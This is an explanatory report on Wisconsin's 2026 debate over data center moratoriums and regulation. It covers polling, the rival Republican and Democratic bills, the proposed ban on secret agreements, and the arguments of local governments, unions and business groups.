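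The PSC figures also show a limit to the case for pausing new approvals. If three projects already under way account for most of the coming demand, a pause could limit demand from later projects, but the state would still need the power plants that serve those three. AB 1099's ban on operation could have applied to them, but only by idling campuses on which companies had already spent billions of dollars.

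### Crowley's shifts and Tiffany's attacks

David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive and Democratic candidate for governor, called for a pause at a campaign stop in Madison on October 20, the day after the Sierra Club's announcement. He said "I think there should be a pause" for as long as the review was going on, according to The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin data center review prompts Crowley to urge temporary halt to projects* (2026). A pause that began when the next governor took office in January 2027 and ended with the review would last about a year. Crowley did not say whether the pause would apply to campuses already under construction or whether he would ask the legislature to impose it.

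Earlier in the race he had declined to embrace a moratorium. He narrowly beat Rep. Francesca Hong of Madison, a sponsor of AB 1099, in the August 11 Democratic primary. WisBusiness' *Dem legislative leaders plan new guardrails on data centers* (2026) reports that he later suggested a possible pause until the state had new safeguards and became more open to ending the industry's sales tax exemption. His October proposal instead tied the pause to a DNR study, allowing construction to resume once the findings were published, even if the legislature had passed no new standards.

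Republican Tom Tiffany used Crowley's initial reluctance to portray him as too friendly to the industry, calling him "data center David", but the attack did not commit Tiffany to a moratorium. When the DNR review became an issue in October, Tiffany promised that his administration would make the department ensure that projects met strict environmental standards before it issued permits. Data centers were an awkward issue for both parties because Republicans had put the sales tax exemption in the 2023–25 budget and Democratic Gov. Tony Evers had signed it.

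Governors in both parties had moved toward statewide pauses by then. In July, Reisman (2026) reported in *Hochul to approve nation’s first state-level data center pause* that New York's Democratic governor would approve one. In September, Republican Gov. Greg Abbott of Texas extended a moratorium on data center approvals to environmental permits, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*. These examples make a pause look less politically extreme than it did when AB 1099 failed, but they don't show that a Wisconsin governor could impose one alone.

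### How far the public supports a pause

Wisconsin voters have turned sharply against large data centers. The Marquette Law School Poll asks registered voters whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs or the costs outweigh the benefits. *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) gives the results through August. The last three columns of the table show the share of each group that said the costs outweigh the benefits.

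| Survey dates | Benefits outweigh costs | Costs outweigh benefits | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15–22, 2025 | 44% | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| February 11–19, 2026 | 29% | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% |
| March 11–18, 2026 | 30% | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% |
| July 8–16, 2026 | 22% | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% |
| August 12–20, 2026 | 21% | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% |

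Marquette's final survey before the November 3 election, released on October 28, put the figure at 76%. The two-point differences since July are too small to mean much. In August, Marquette asked only half its sample this question, about 445 people, and the margin of error was 5.7 percentage points, according to its methodology statement (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026). The results for each party are even less precise.

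The question's wording changed once. Every version first mentioned "several large data centers being proposed or under construction in Wisconsin". The October 2025 version also said that Microsoft had recently dropped a project after community opposition. That reminder could have made respondents more critical, so the change probably doesn't explain the higher disapproval in later surveys.

The Washington Examiner's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reported that the poll's director, Charles Franklin, said there was no difference by party. Ten months later, Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to say the costs outweighed the benefits. Opposition was still bipartisan, but it had grown much more among Democrats.

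In an August Marquette poll, 67% of registered voters favored "a ban on data center construction for at least a year" and 33% opposed it. Support was 83% among Democrats, 67% among independents and 53% among Republicans. In each group, support for a ban was 11 to 13 points lower than the share who said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, so some voters evidently dislike the projects but would not ban them, even temporarily.

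Two-thirds is still strong support, and it is better evidence for a pause than the more widely quoted 76%. However, it fits Crowley's proposal better than it fits AB 1099, because Marquette asked about construction, not operation, and did not mention a prohibition with no end date or the 14 conditions. Marquette also did not ask whether voters would accept a pause if it meant losing construction jobs or local tax revenue.

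Local votes are harder to interpret. In *Big Tech wants Wisconsin land for data centers*, a guest opinion column in Wisconsin Watch, Keeping (2026) reported that voters in Wrightstown, south of Green Bay, had overwhelmingly rejected data center development. Voters who don't want a data center in their own community may not object to one elsewhere, so a local rejection is as consistent with local limits like Madison's as with a statewide pause.

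Few voters consider data centers their top issue. In August, 5% named them as their most important issue and 7% as their second. In the autumn survey, 4% put them first, which ranked them ninth, while 48% chose the cost of living. Some of the 48% may have been thinking of electric bills, but the poll doesn't show how many. Campaigns gave data centers more attention than this ranking would suggest. WisBusiness found that more than 80 general-election ads mentioned them. Those ads cost over $29.2 million, which made data centers the fourth-largest topic by spending, though the total includes ads mainly about other topics, such as taxes.

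### Why Democratic leaders reject a moratorium

Democrats won control of both houses of the legislature in November, but their leaders don't support a moratorium. "That's not the frame we're in right now," said Greta Neubauer, who will lead the Assembly majority. She told WisPolitics that the economy was changing and that her goal was to get Wisconsin residents the best deal possible. Her district includes Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant. Dianne Hesselbein, the incoming Senate leader, also opposes a moratorium. Both plan to start from regulatory bills Democrats have already written.

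Neubauer's answer depends on the state being able to get good terms while projects continue. Supporters of a pause think the state has more leverage before it lets companies build. The change in control weakens one of their arguments, since a majority that wants standards may be able to pass them without the pressure of a halt. But that leaves open how to handle projects that seek approval in the meantime.

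The leaders also have to consider construction unions, which support the projects for the jobs they bring and are important allies of the Democratic Party. Voters favor a one-year ban by two to one, but so few rank data centers as their top issue that lawmakers may see little electoral risk in choosing regulation instead.

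## The case for statewide rules without a pause

Both parties in the legislature had proposed statewide rules for data centers before Democrats introduced AB 1099, the moratorium bill, in February 2026. Democrats introduced AB 722 and its Senate companion, SB 729, in early December 2025, and Republicans followed with AB 840 and SB 843 in January. Either party's bills would have let companies keep building while the state set rules on electricity costs, water use and other matters.

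Sponsors on both sides thought local governments needed the state's help. Sen. Jodi Habush Sinykin, who wrote SB 729, and Rep. Shae Sortwell, a Republican cosponsor of AB 840, appeared together at a Wisconsin Policy Forum event in September. According to WisBusiness' *FRI AM News* (2026), Habush Sinykin said communities had passed dozens of moratoriums because refusing projects was the only real control they had. Sortwell said small towns lacked the resources to handle them, and that their boards were more used to dealing with loose farm animals and drunk drivers hitting road signs.

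On this view, local moratoriums result from the state's failure to act, and a town that could rely on state standards would have less reason to refuse a project. That is plausible for residents worried about electricity costs, but less so for those who object to losing farmland or living beside a data center campus. Neither bill would have limited their community's power to reject a project.

Maggie Brickerman, president of the Wisconsin Technology Council, told the same audience that stopping a data center would not stop AI from developing. This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to slow AI by blocking projects in Wisconsin. But most supporters of a pause want to protect Wisconsin residents from the costs of data centers, and a pause might do that however fast AI develops elsewhere.

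### How the two bills compared

The table compares AB 722 with the version of AB 840 that the Assembly passed. The texts are in the Wisconsin Legislature's *AB722* (2025) and *Assembly Substitute Amendment 1, to Assembly Bill 840* (2026).

| Subject | AB 840 (Republican) | AB 722 (Democratic) |
|---|---|---|
| Electric bills | No utility costs of serving large data centers may fall on other customers | A separate rate class for very large customers, with a rate case every two years |
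| Renewable power | Any renewable plant that mainly serves a large data center must be on its site | 70% of annual electricity, as a condition of the sales tax exemption |
| Water | Closed-loop cooling or a system that uses no more water; annual report to the DNR | No limit on cooling; local governments publish each data center's annual use |
| Wages and hiring | Developers "encourage" the hiring of Wisconsin residents | Prevailing wage, or the union rate if higher, on large projects |
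| Annual fee | None | $2 million or more for customers that need at least 100 megawatts |
| Unfinished projects | A bond to cover restoring the land | None |
| Energy reporting | None | Quarterly reports from utilities on each data center's energy sources |
| Building standards | None | Green building certification within three years of opening |

Republicans changed AB 840 considerably in the 11 days between its introduction and the floor vote. The first version, in the Wisconsin Legislature's *2025 Assembly Bill 840* (2026), covered data centers of every size and allowed only closed-loop cooling. The amended version covered only a "large data center" and exempted data centers already operating or under construction from the rules on cooling, bonds and renewable power.

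A data center counted as large if its computers used more than 20 gigawatt-hours of electricity or needed more than 100 megawatts, but the text didn't specify a period for the 20 gigawatt-hours. If the period was a year, an average draw of about 2.3 megawatts would have been enough, far below the 100-megawatt threshold. The largest buildings Madison plans to allow, which might draw 15 to 60 megawatts, would then have counted as large.

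AB 840 also added together the electricity use of all data centers under common ownership, so the bill could have covered every site of a company with many small server sites. The Wisconsin Cable Communications Association recommended a clearer definition before the amendment, according to the state's lobbying record for *Assembly Bill 840*. AT&T Wisconsin registered against the bill three days after the Assembly passed it, without giving a reason.

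### Two ways to protect other customers' electric bills

AB 840 contained the stronger guarantee on electric bills. It would have required the PSC, which sets utility rates, to ensure that other customers paid none of the cost of serving large data centers, but it did not specify how.

Suppose a utility builds a gas plant that serves a data center for most of the year and households on the hottest days. The first version of AB 840 applied to equipment that "primarily" served a data center. If the data center used 60% of the plant, its owner might have had to cover the whole cost, but the rule would not have applied if it used 40%. The amended version removed this cutoff by covering all utility costs of serving large data centers, but it left the PSC to decide how to divide the plant's cost.

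The PSC testified at the time that it lacked the regulatory authority to guarantee this protection (Irvine, 2026, *Stroud says previous session bill pushing data centers to use renewable energy*). Rep. Angela Stroud, who wrote AB 722, said AB 840 contained nothing the PSC could put into practice. Habush Sinykin said its vague language would invite litigation.

AB 722 would have required the PSC to review electric utilities' special rates for very large customers. Stroud offered the same provisions on the Assembly floor in the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Substitute Amendment 2, to Assembly Bill 840* (2026), which would have given the PSC until December 15, 2027 to define a class of "very large" customers for each utility. A utility with special rates for such customers would then have filed a rate case by April 1 of every other year, showing what it cost to serve them and what it expected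 to spend. If the PSC found the rates unreasonable or discriminatory, it would have had to change them.

The Democratic bill, AB 722, would have given regulators more tools than AB 840 but offered customers a weaker guarantee. The PSC already applies the "just and reasonable" standard, and commissioners could disagree about what a data center's fair share includes. AB 722 would mainly have forced utilities to disclose their costs and defend the rates regularly. The two approaches could be combined, using AB 722's rate cases to enforce AB 840's ban on cost shifting.

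Neither bill fully addressed the worry that companies would build before the rules existed. AB 840 exempted existing data centers from its rules on cooling, bonds and renewable power, though not from its ban on cost shifting. Stroud's amendment first applied the new rate process to rates or agreements that utilities submitted after the law took effect. Read literally, that would have left out earlier agreements. Since the session ended, the PSC has approved We Energies' proposal to serve data centers and other large customers as a separate class, so lawmakers writing a new bill will have to specify whether its rules apply to rates already in place.

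### Fees, wages and the tax exemption in AB 722

AB 722 would have charged an annual fee to any customer, including a factory, that needed at least 100 megawatts. The fee started at $2 million, rose to $3 million at 250 megawatts, and grew by $1 million for each further 250-megawatt step. A 1.3-gigawatt campus, the size of the one in Port Washington, would have paid $7 million a year. That is less than 0.05% of Vantage's $15 billion investment, so the fee alone would probably not have driven away a project of that size. Half the money would have gone to a state fund for energy efficiency, renewable energy and help with low-income households' energy bills, and half to a "green bank" that finances clean energy projects.

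The wage rule would have required companies to pay construction workers the prevailing wage, a standard rate for each trade, whether or not the companies claimed a tax break. It would have applied to data centers of at least 25,000 square feet with at least $250 million of investment within five years.

By contrast, the 70% renewable requirement was a condition of the sales tax exemption, which frees qualified data centers from sales tax on most purchases. A company that paid the tax could have used any amount of gas power. If a company claimed the exemption and then missed the target, WEDC, the state's economic development agency, would have had to revoke the company's certification or grant it more time. Contracts would also have had to include terms for recovering the tax benefit.

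The 70% target was more lenient than AB 1099's requirement of 100% newly built renewable power, because the power didn't have to come from new plants. A 1.3-gigawatt campus would still have needed about 2.7 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, compared with about 3.9 gigawatts under AB 1099. The test used annual totals, so a data center could have run on gas at night and made up for it with solar power at other times.

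AB 840's protection against abandoned projects was also narrow. The developer's bond would have covered land restoration only if the project's conditional use permit, a type of local zoning approval, expired before construction was finished. It would not have paid to demolish a completed data center that later closed. The restoration rule might not have applied at all to projects that didn't need a conditional use permit.

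### Why the on-site rule drew so much opposition

AB 840's most disputed sentence required any renewable energy plant that primarily served a large data center to be on the data center's site, while a gas plant could be anywhere.

Few sites have room for enough renewable power. If solar panels need about seven acres per megawatt, covering all 672 acres of the Port Washington site would yield about 96 megawatts in full sun, less than a tenth of the campus's demand. AB 840 would have barred a company from making up the difference with a wind or solar farm built elsewhere mainly for its own use.

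Environmental groups therefore expected the rule to increase gas use. The River Alliance of Wisconsin said it would probably discourage renewable energy use entirely (Carter, 2026, *Wisconsin's Data Center Reckoning*). Habush Sinykin argued that it would block the cheapest sources of power and raise costs for everyone, which would undercut the bill's aim of protecting customers. The City of Madison told the state that the rule would greatly reduce the potential for renewable power at data centers, especially in urban areas with little space.

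Technology companies objected to the rule because many have promised investors or customers that they will buy clean power. Stroud called it a "non-starter" for many companies that wanted to come to Wisconsin. Carter, a lawyer whose firm helped found the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, an industry group, also said the industry was critical of it.

The sponsors gave two reasons for it. In Spears's *Assembly passes GOP bill to regulate data centers in Wisconsin* (2026), Rep. Shannon Zimmerman, the bill's lead author, said on-site plants would ensure that the community hosting the data center also got the energy jobs. Sen. Romaine Quinn, who led the effort in the Senate, wanted to protect farmland. In WisPolitics' *Senate committee signs off on data center bills* (2026), he accused Democrats of caring more about spreading solar projects across farmland than about regulating data centers. Carter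 said another purpose was to stop developers from benefiting from renewable projects that other customers had paid for.

Zimmerman's point has some merit, because a town that hosts a solar farm for a distant data center has its landscape changed without gaining the data center's tax base. The farmland argument is weaker because the bill did not define a data center's "site" or limit its size, so a developer could have bought neighboring fields and put panels on them. A ban on solar farms on productive farmland, whoever used the power, would have served Quinn's aim more directly.

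### Who registered for and against the bills

Wisconsin requires lobbying groups to register their interest in a bill. On AB 840, two groups registered in favor, 20 against and 21 as "other", and one did not disclose its position. On Senate Bill 729, 10 groups had registered in favor by mid-January 2026, one against and one as "other".

| Group | AB 840 | SB 729, by mid-January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
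| Six construction unions, including electricians, carpenters and laborers | Against | For |
| Sierra Club and Wisconsin Conservation Voters | Against | For |
| Clean Wisconsin | Undisclosed | For |
| Citizens Utility Board, which represents utility customers | Against | Not registered |
| TechNet, a technology trade group, and AT&T | Against | Not registered |
| Wisconsin Data Center Coalition and the large electric utilities | Other | Not registered |
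| Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce | Other | Against |
| Wisconsin Farm Bureau Federation | For | Not registered |
| Associated Builders and Contractors | For, as amended | Not registered |

Britt Cudaback, a spokesperson for Gov. Tony Evers, said environmentalists, labor, utilities and data center companies all agreed that AB 840 was bad (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin GOP pushes bill to restrict renewables for data centers*). The lobbying record clearly supports this for environmental groups and unions, but the utilities and the data center coalition registered as "other", which could mean anything from mild interest to serious objections. RENEW Wisconsin, which promotes renewable energy, chose "other" even though its comment opposed the on-site rule.

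It is also unclear how much the on-site rule mattered to the unions. None of the four groups that named the rule in written comments was a union. Union members build solar and wind farms, so they had a reason to dislike it. But AB 840 also lacked the wage guarantee in the Democratic bill, SB 729, and all six construction unions that backed SB 729 opposed AB 840. The missing guarantee alone could explain their opposition.

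The two supporters are easier to understand. The Farm Bureau's position fits Quinn's farmland argument, and Associated Builders and Contractors represents many nonunion contractors that would gain little from a prevailing wage. The contractors' group accounted for 35 of the 76 hours of lobbying that all groups reported on the proposal in the second half of 2025, before Republicans had formally introduced it.

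### How AB 840 passed the Assembly and died in the Senate

AB 840 moved through the Assembly quickly. Republicans introduced it on January 9, held a hearing on January 14 and sent it out of committee the next day on a 7 to 3 vote, according to the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 840* (2026). On January 20 the Assembly voted 53 to 45 against sending it to the energy committee for more study.

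Democrats then tried to replace the bill. Republicans set aside Stroud's full alternative, with its wage, fee and renewable provisions, by a vote of 55 to 43. Stroud's shorter version, the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Substitute Amendment 3, to Assembly Bill 840* (2026), contained only the rate class for very large customers. The presiding officer ruled it not germane, meaning it strayed too far from the original bill, and the Assembly upheld the ruling by 56 to 42. Both versions would have removed AB 840's water, bond and on-site rules.

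The Assembly passed AB 840 by 53 to 44 that day. Republican Joy Goeben voted against it, and Democrats Steve Doyle and Jodi Emerson voted for it. Emerson had also cosponsored AB 722, so she supported both approaches. Greta Neubauer, then the Democratic minority leader, called the process rushed. Assembly Speaker Robin Vos, a Republican, said the bill reflected what citizens had told lawmakers. He thought the Democratic alternative would matter little except to union activists and people who wanted "renewable energy everywhere".

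The Senate's utilities committee heard testimony on AB 840 on February 17 and approved it 3 to 2 on March 13, with both Democrats opposed. Quinn said he was still seeking votes from fellow Republicans but was confident he would get enough. The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it died on March 23 with the session's other unfinished bills. Republicans held the majority and could have passed it without Democratic votes, so they were partly responsible for its failure.

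The Democratic bill did not get as far. The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 729* (2025) lists a hearing on the same day in February but no committee vote.

AB 840 passed the full Assembly and a Senate committee, and the same committee approved a ban on secret data center agreements, but no data center regulation bill got a vote on the Senate floor. Kertscher (2026) wrongly wrote in *New Democratic Leadership Eyes Wisconsin Data Center Regulations* that none of the year's data center bills "got a vote". Kertscher's earlier article, *Wisconsin communities face scrutiny over data center secrecy beyond use of NDAs* (2026), had reported the votes correctly.

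### The proposed ban on secret agreements

The bill that came closest to bipartisan agreement concerned nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), in which officials promise a developer to keep a proposal secret. Two Republicans, Rep. Clint Moses of Menomonie and Sen. André Jacque, introduced it as AB 1036 and SB 969 after Wisconsin Watch, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that local officials had signed such agreements for at least four large projects. The newsroom later found a fifth. In October, *State Data Center NDAs Far More Extensive Than Public Knew* (Kertscher, 2026) reported that the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation had also signed NDAs, including three for projects where the local government had not signed one.

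| Project | Local NDA | WEDC NDA | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menomonie | February 2024 | August 2023 | July 2025 |
| Beaver Dam | December 2023 | August 2023 | February 2025 |
| Kenosha | May 2024 | None found | About November 2024 |
| Town of Beloit | February 2025 | None found | March 2026 |
| Janesville | September 2025 | None found | July 2025 |
| DeForest | None | February 2025 | October 2025 |
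| Mount Pleasant | None | January 2023 | March 2023 |
| Port Washington | None | July 2025 | About January 2025 |

In Beaver Dam, a nonprofit that serves as the city's economic development arm signed a confidentiality agreement with Balloonist LLC, a shell company that did not reveal Meta's involvement. The agreement covered even "the existence of the project". In July 2024 the city council voted 12 to 0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, and in November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center. Trent Campbell, who leads the nonprofit, said the city had been as transparent as it could be, and that for months no one knew whether the project would go ahead.

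SB 969 would have barred data centers and local governments from making any agreement to conceal a project's details or prevent public review, according to BillTrack50's *WI SB969* (2026). It exempted agreements made solely to protect a trade secret. If either side broke the ban, the local government could not approve the project. The bill did not name state agencies, and Moses told Kertscher that he would add WEDC to a new version in January.

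The Senate utilities committee approved SB 969 by 4 to 1 on the same day it approved AB 840. Sen. Melissa Ratcliff, a Democrat, cast the only vote against it, saying the ban would keep local officials from getting the information they needed to negotiate benefits for their communities. Jacque told critics in general that a good project "should be able to survive a little daylight". The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 969* (2026) lists two Democrats who joined as sponsors on March 19, but the Assembly had already adjourned without passing its version. The bill died four days later.

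Business groups argue that banning confidentiality agreements for data center projects would deter investment. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Lawmakers Move To Ban Data Center Gag Orders On Local Officials* (2026) reported that the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition and Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce both registered against the legislation. Tricia Braun, the coalition's director and a former WEDC executive, told Wisconsin Watch that companies don't want competitors to learn where they are going or how fast. WEDC says confidentiality helps Wisconsin compete for projects. The nonpartisan Wisconsin Policy Forum has warned that a ban could have a chilling effect and urged officials to consider limiting the agreements instead.

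Little evidence yet shows how large that effect would be. Port Washington's mayor, Ted Neitzke, said his city had refused to sign an NDA and that developers would "find a way to operate" without one. The city still got a $15 billion campus. But one case can't show how companies would respond to a statewide ban, particularly since Vantage and Oracle later got NDAs from WEDC. Delaware has banned state and local governments from signing NDAs since August, and the governors of Pennsylvania and Virginia have barred state agencies from doing so, but all three restrictions are too new to show whether investment falls.

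Braun said the public should hear about a proposal once staff have checked basics such as zoning and utility capacity and the proposal is ready for elected officials to consider. Beaver Dam did not meet even that standard, since its council voted twice on the project before the announcement. Nor did Menomonie, whose council changed its zoning in April 2024 to count data centers as warehouses, 15 months before residents learned of the proposal. Braun's standard suggests a possible compromise, a rule that would keep early talks private but require disclosure before any such vote.

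Even a complete ban on NDAs would not guarantee openness. Habush Sinykin blamed NDAs for the late notice to Port Washington residents, but the city had none, and WEDC signed its NDAs about six months after the public announcement. The city gave residents emails about the project without the attached documents, and a judge found that response incomplete. In DeForest, which also had no local NDA, village staff discussed strategy with the developer seven months before the announcement.

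### What the incoming government plans

Democrats will control the governor's office and the legislature once the new officeholders are sworn in on January 4, 2027. Governor-elect David Crowley suggested a pause during the campaign but has deferred to legislative leaders on new laws since winning. The two leaders, Hesselbein in the Senate and Neubauer in the Assembly, cosponsored AB 722 and SB 729, which Hesselbein has named as a starting point. She told WisBusiness that new restrictions were a priority but would not be the session's first bill.

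Stroud is preparing what she calls "version 2.0" of the package. In November she said that Democrats agreed on everything in the original and would add to it, without giving details. She told Kertscher that negotiations over a bill Crowley would sign were just beginning and would take about two months. She also expects both parties to support integrated resource planning by the PSC. Quinn still thinks his own bill should be the starting point, but Republicans will no longer control what reaches the floor.

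A ban on secret agreements has a good chance of passing. Crowley and Hesselbein support one, and Moses expects it to be popular whoever is in charge. Neubauer has not taken a public position. Sen. Mark Spreitzer, who will be the Senate's president and cosponsored SB 969, would let companies keep trade secrets confidential but not the existence of a project.

The sales tax exemption could be harder to settle. Crowley now backs full repeal, but he has changed his position more than once. In July he said he wanted the exemption repealed, and in August he suggested that data centers could earn a tax break if, among other conditions, they relied solely on renewable power and guaranteed that serving them would not raise other customers' rates. Neubauer has said only that lawmakers need to look at the exemption, and Hesselbein wants to consult her caucus first. Repeal would also undo part of AB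 722, because the bill's 70% renewable requirement was a condition of the exemption. Lawmakers would then have to impose the requirement directly or find another incentive.

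## The case against moratoriums

The Wisconsin Institute for Law & Liberty (WILL), a conservative law firm and policy group in Milwaukee, calls a moratorium "the deliberate avoidance" of a decision. In WILL's *Data Centers Don’t Require a Moratorium. They Require Leadership*, policy manager Sam Krebs accepts that data centers raise real concerns about noise, land, water and energy. But Krebs argues that every hospital, factory and subdivision also involves tradeoffs, and that elected officials should weigh them for each project.

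The argument depends on three claims:

- Local governments can manage the harms project by project, through siting rules, setbacks and construction standards.
- Officials already have the legal tools for that review, so they don't need to stop approvals first.
- Delay costs a community construction jobs and property tax, and costs the country ground in its competition with China over AI.

Krebs, writing after Dane County's vote in June 2026, wrongly described the county's measure as a pause on "all data center development". The measure covers only hyperscale data centers in unincorporated areas, according to WisBusiness' *Dane County Board* (2026), a press release from the board. Isthmus reported that it would not affect cities, villages or the six towns that had opted out of county zoning. A company could still apply to build a small data center in a town under county zoning, or a large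 one in a village willing to have it.

WILL does not always side with the industry, and is fighting a utility's attempt to take private land in Ozaukee County, which includes Port Washington, for data center infrastructure. Krebs says secrecy and the unfair use of eminent domain, the power to take private land for public purposes, help explain why local opposition forms so quickly.

### Business groups and construction unions

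Zach Brandon, president of the Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce, told Isthmus that Madison's pause risked becoming a "permanent disadvantage of this region" because demand for data centers was growing so fast. He thought officials should tell companies offering multibillion-dollar investments what it would take "to get to yes". The Chamber would also oppose a statewide moratorium. It had taken no position on either party's regulatory bill, but Brandon liked that both tried to protect utility customers without ruling out projects.

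Brandon's example of a local company solving hard technical problems was Epic Systems, which makes health care software in Verona, just outside Madison, where the city's pause doesn't apply. *Winning the AI Race* (Guo and Seshadri, 2026) lists a $347 million Epic data center project in Verona as in progress. The pause also doesn't stop a company in Madison from adding servers to support its own business. Brandon's complaint is therefore mostly about the signal a pause sends to investors.

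Wade Goodsell of Wisconsin Manufacturers & Commerce, the statewide business lobby, made the same complaint about Dane County, telling WisPolitics that communities had to decide whether they were "red tape or red carpet". Some Wisconsin manufacturers profit directly from the boom. Guo and Seshadri, economists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, count at least $1.6 billion in data center orders and backlog at three of them. But those companies supply projects across the country, so a pause in one city or county would barely affect their sales.

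Opponents of a pause in Milwaukee proposed regulating data centers instead. Jannene (2026), in *Commission Endorses Milwaukee Data Center Moratorium After Fiery Hearing*, quotes two letters to the city. Andrew Davis of the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce urged the council to reject the moratorium and promptly write clear, enforceable standards. Chris Mambu Rasch of Building Advantage, which promotes union construction, wanted the city to review each data center individually as a special use under its zoning rules.

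Construction unions have the most direct interest, because their members build data centers. The North Central States Regional Council of Carpenters' *Union built, Wisconsin grown, committed to community* backed the $12 billion campus that QTS proposed in DeForest, saying the project would support more than 5,000 construction jobs over a decade. Pat Nilsen, who leads the council, said in WPR's *Wisconsin construction labor leaders say data centers will grow long term jobs* that projects this large let the union recruit apprentices and give them the on-the-job hours they need.

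National unions have campaigned against moratoriums more broadly. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged members to oppose moratorium bills because bans "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs", according to E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. The UA, the plumbers and pipefitters' union, responded to a congressman's call for a national halt by promising to protect its members' work (*Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds*, 2026). Its president, Mark McManus, told Fortune (2026) that data centers would still get built if the union supported a moratorium. If he is right, a local pause would move many of the jobs instead of eliminating them.

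Unions are divided over data centers. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* reported that about half a dozen leaders of unions in the AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, stood with Sen. Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a national moratorium. Some union members expect AI to take their jobs, while the building trades see data centers as a source of work.

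Elected officials who opposed a local pause are harder to find. No Madison alder voted against the city's moratorium. In Sheboygan, Alderman Joseph Heidemann objected that the council had heard only that data centers were "all bad, bad, bad" and had never discussed the other side, according to FOX6 News' *Sheboygan data center moratorium considered; what you need to know*. Like Madison, Sheboygan had no project pending. Its council later passed a 12-month moratorium unanimously, according to The Business News' *‘Purely a proactive approach’* (2026).

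### A data center company that supports Milwaukee's pause

Tricia Braun of the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition dislikes moratoriums, but she told WisPolitics it was "not a terrible thing" for a city to take time to decide what type and size of data center it wanted. She hoped communities would use the time to set ground rules and then talk to developers. Goodsell, by contrast, opposed any effort to slow development.

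Data Holdings, which runs a data center on Milwaukee's west side, went further and supported the city's moratorium. The Forest County Potawatomi Community, a tribal nation, owns the company. Its general manager, Ryan Brooks, told the City Plan Commission in September that the facility had about 80 customers and was "not a hyperscaler". The Common Council then unanimously approved a one-year pause (Jannene, 2026, *Council Unanimously Approves Data Center Moratorium*). *This local data center backs Milwaukee's data center moratorium* (Morales, 2026) reported on October 22 that the company still supported it.

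Less than three weeks later, news broke that the tribe had applied to expand the data center. Milwaukee's moratorium covers expansions as well as new facilities, but it exempts projects that seek a "detailed planned development", a zoning change that requires site-specific approval by the Plan Commission and the council. Data Holdings already has such a plan for its site and wants to amend it. *Potawatomi Plans to Test Milwaukee’s Data Center Moratorium* (Jannene, 2026) describes the project as a 59,000-square-foot addition to a 46,000-square-foot building. Brooks said the expansion was at an early stage and would not turn the business into a hyperscale AI development.

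Data Holdings had commercial reasons to support the pause. The moratorium makes it harder for competitors to open in the city, and the exemption gives the company a way to grow. The company also benefits if residents distinguish its building from the billion-dollar campuses they dislike. Brooks may have been sincere, but the company's support is weak evidence that pauses are harmless to the industry, since this one might not stop Data Holdings' plans.

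Milwaukee's exemption is also a compromise between a pause and project review. The city stopped routine approvals but let developers ask the council to judge individual projects. Madison's moratorium has no such exemption for the data centers it covers.

### Can cities manage the harms project by project?

WILL's claim is largely right for noise and land use, and Madison's proposal supports it. The city wants to manage those harms with buffers, size limits, walls around equipment and noise plans, the kinds of measures Krebs recommends. On these harms, WILL and the city disagree more about whether to halt approvals while the rules are written than about the rules themselves. Krebs also says better cooling systems are reducing water use, and cites Microsoft's system in Mount Pleasant.

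Krebs calls the evidence on electricity prices mixed and says a new customer can lower costs for everyone if the grid can serve it without added capacity. Wisconsin doesn't meet that condition, because Guo and Seshadri conclude that the state will need new power plants and transmission lines to meet the expected growth in demand.

Some developers have promised to cover these costs. The Badger Institute, a free-market think tank, reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, pledged in January that the company would ask regulators to set its rates high enough to pay for the infrastructure it needed. But the PSC sets those rates, so a city council reviewing a single project cannot enforce the pledge, and a city moratorium cannot fix the problem either. Electricity costs are therefore a poor reason for Madison to pause, and also a poor example of what local review can manage.

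WILL's lawsuit points to another gap. Even if a city puts a data center in an industrial district, far from any home, a utility may still try to take someone's land several miles away for the equipment that serves it. Reviewing the data center's site would not protect that landowner.

### Were Madison's existing rules good enough?

Guo and Seshadri argue that ordinary local authority can stop an unwanted project without a moratorium. They cite DeForest, which rejected the QTS campus by refusing to annex the land. They argue against a statewide pause and want communities to keep their usual power over land use.

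DeForest officials could decline QTS's proposal because the company needed the village to agree to annexation. Madison would not necessarily have had that option. A company with a suitable site already inside the city might have needed only routine approval under the old telecommunications rules, which did not define a data center and, the City of Madison says, imposed "very few controls".

Waiting for an application before writing new rules would have been risky. Boardman Clark warns that a developer may gain a right to finish a project despite a later zoning change, typically once it has applied for a building permit. A company that applied before the city finished drafting its new rules could have kept the right to build under the old ones.

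Milwaukee's code did not define a data center either, so planning manager Tanya Fonseca called the city's moratorium a "stopgap." In Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Will Pursue Data Center Moratorium*, Ald. Marina Dimitrijevic said the moratorium's purpose was to keep developers from filing proposals before the council could set rules.

Opponents could answer that a city should immediately pass a short ordinance defining data centers and requiring special review for large ones. Mambu Rasch proposed something close to this, and it might have protected Madison without a complete halt. But reviewers would still have needed standards for noise, size and distance from homes, and staff spent most of 2026 developing them. Until they finished, developers would have had little idea what the city would approve.

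Rules written quickly can also miss the projects that residents care about. Dimitrijevic had drafted regulations for Milwaukee before a developer proposed a 19,000-square-foot data center in a vacant Walmart. Neighbors opposed the project, but her draft would not have affected it because it was under 20,000 square feet. In *Why We Support a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers*, Dimitrijevic and fellow alder Stamper present the choice as whether residents "help write the rules, or simply live with them".

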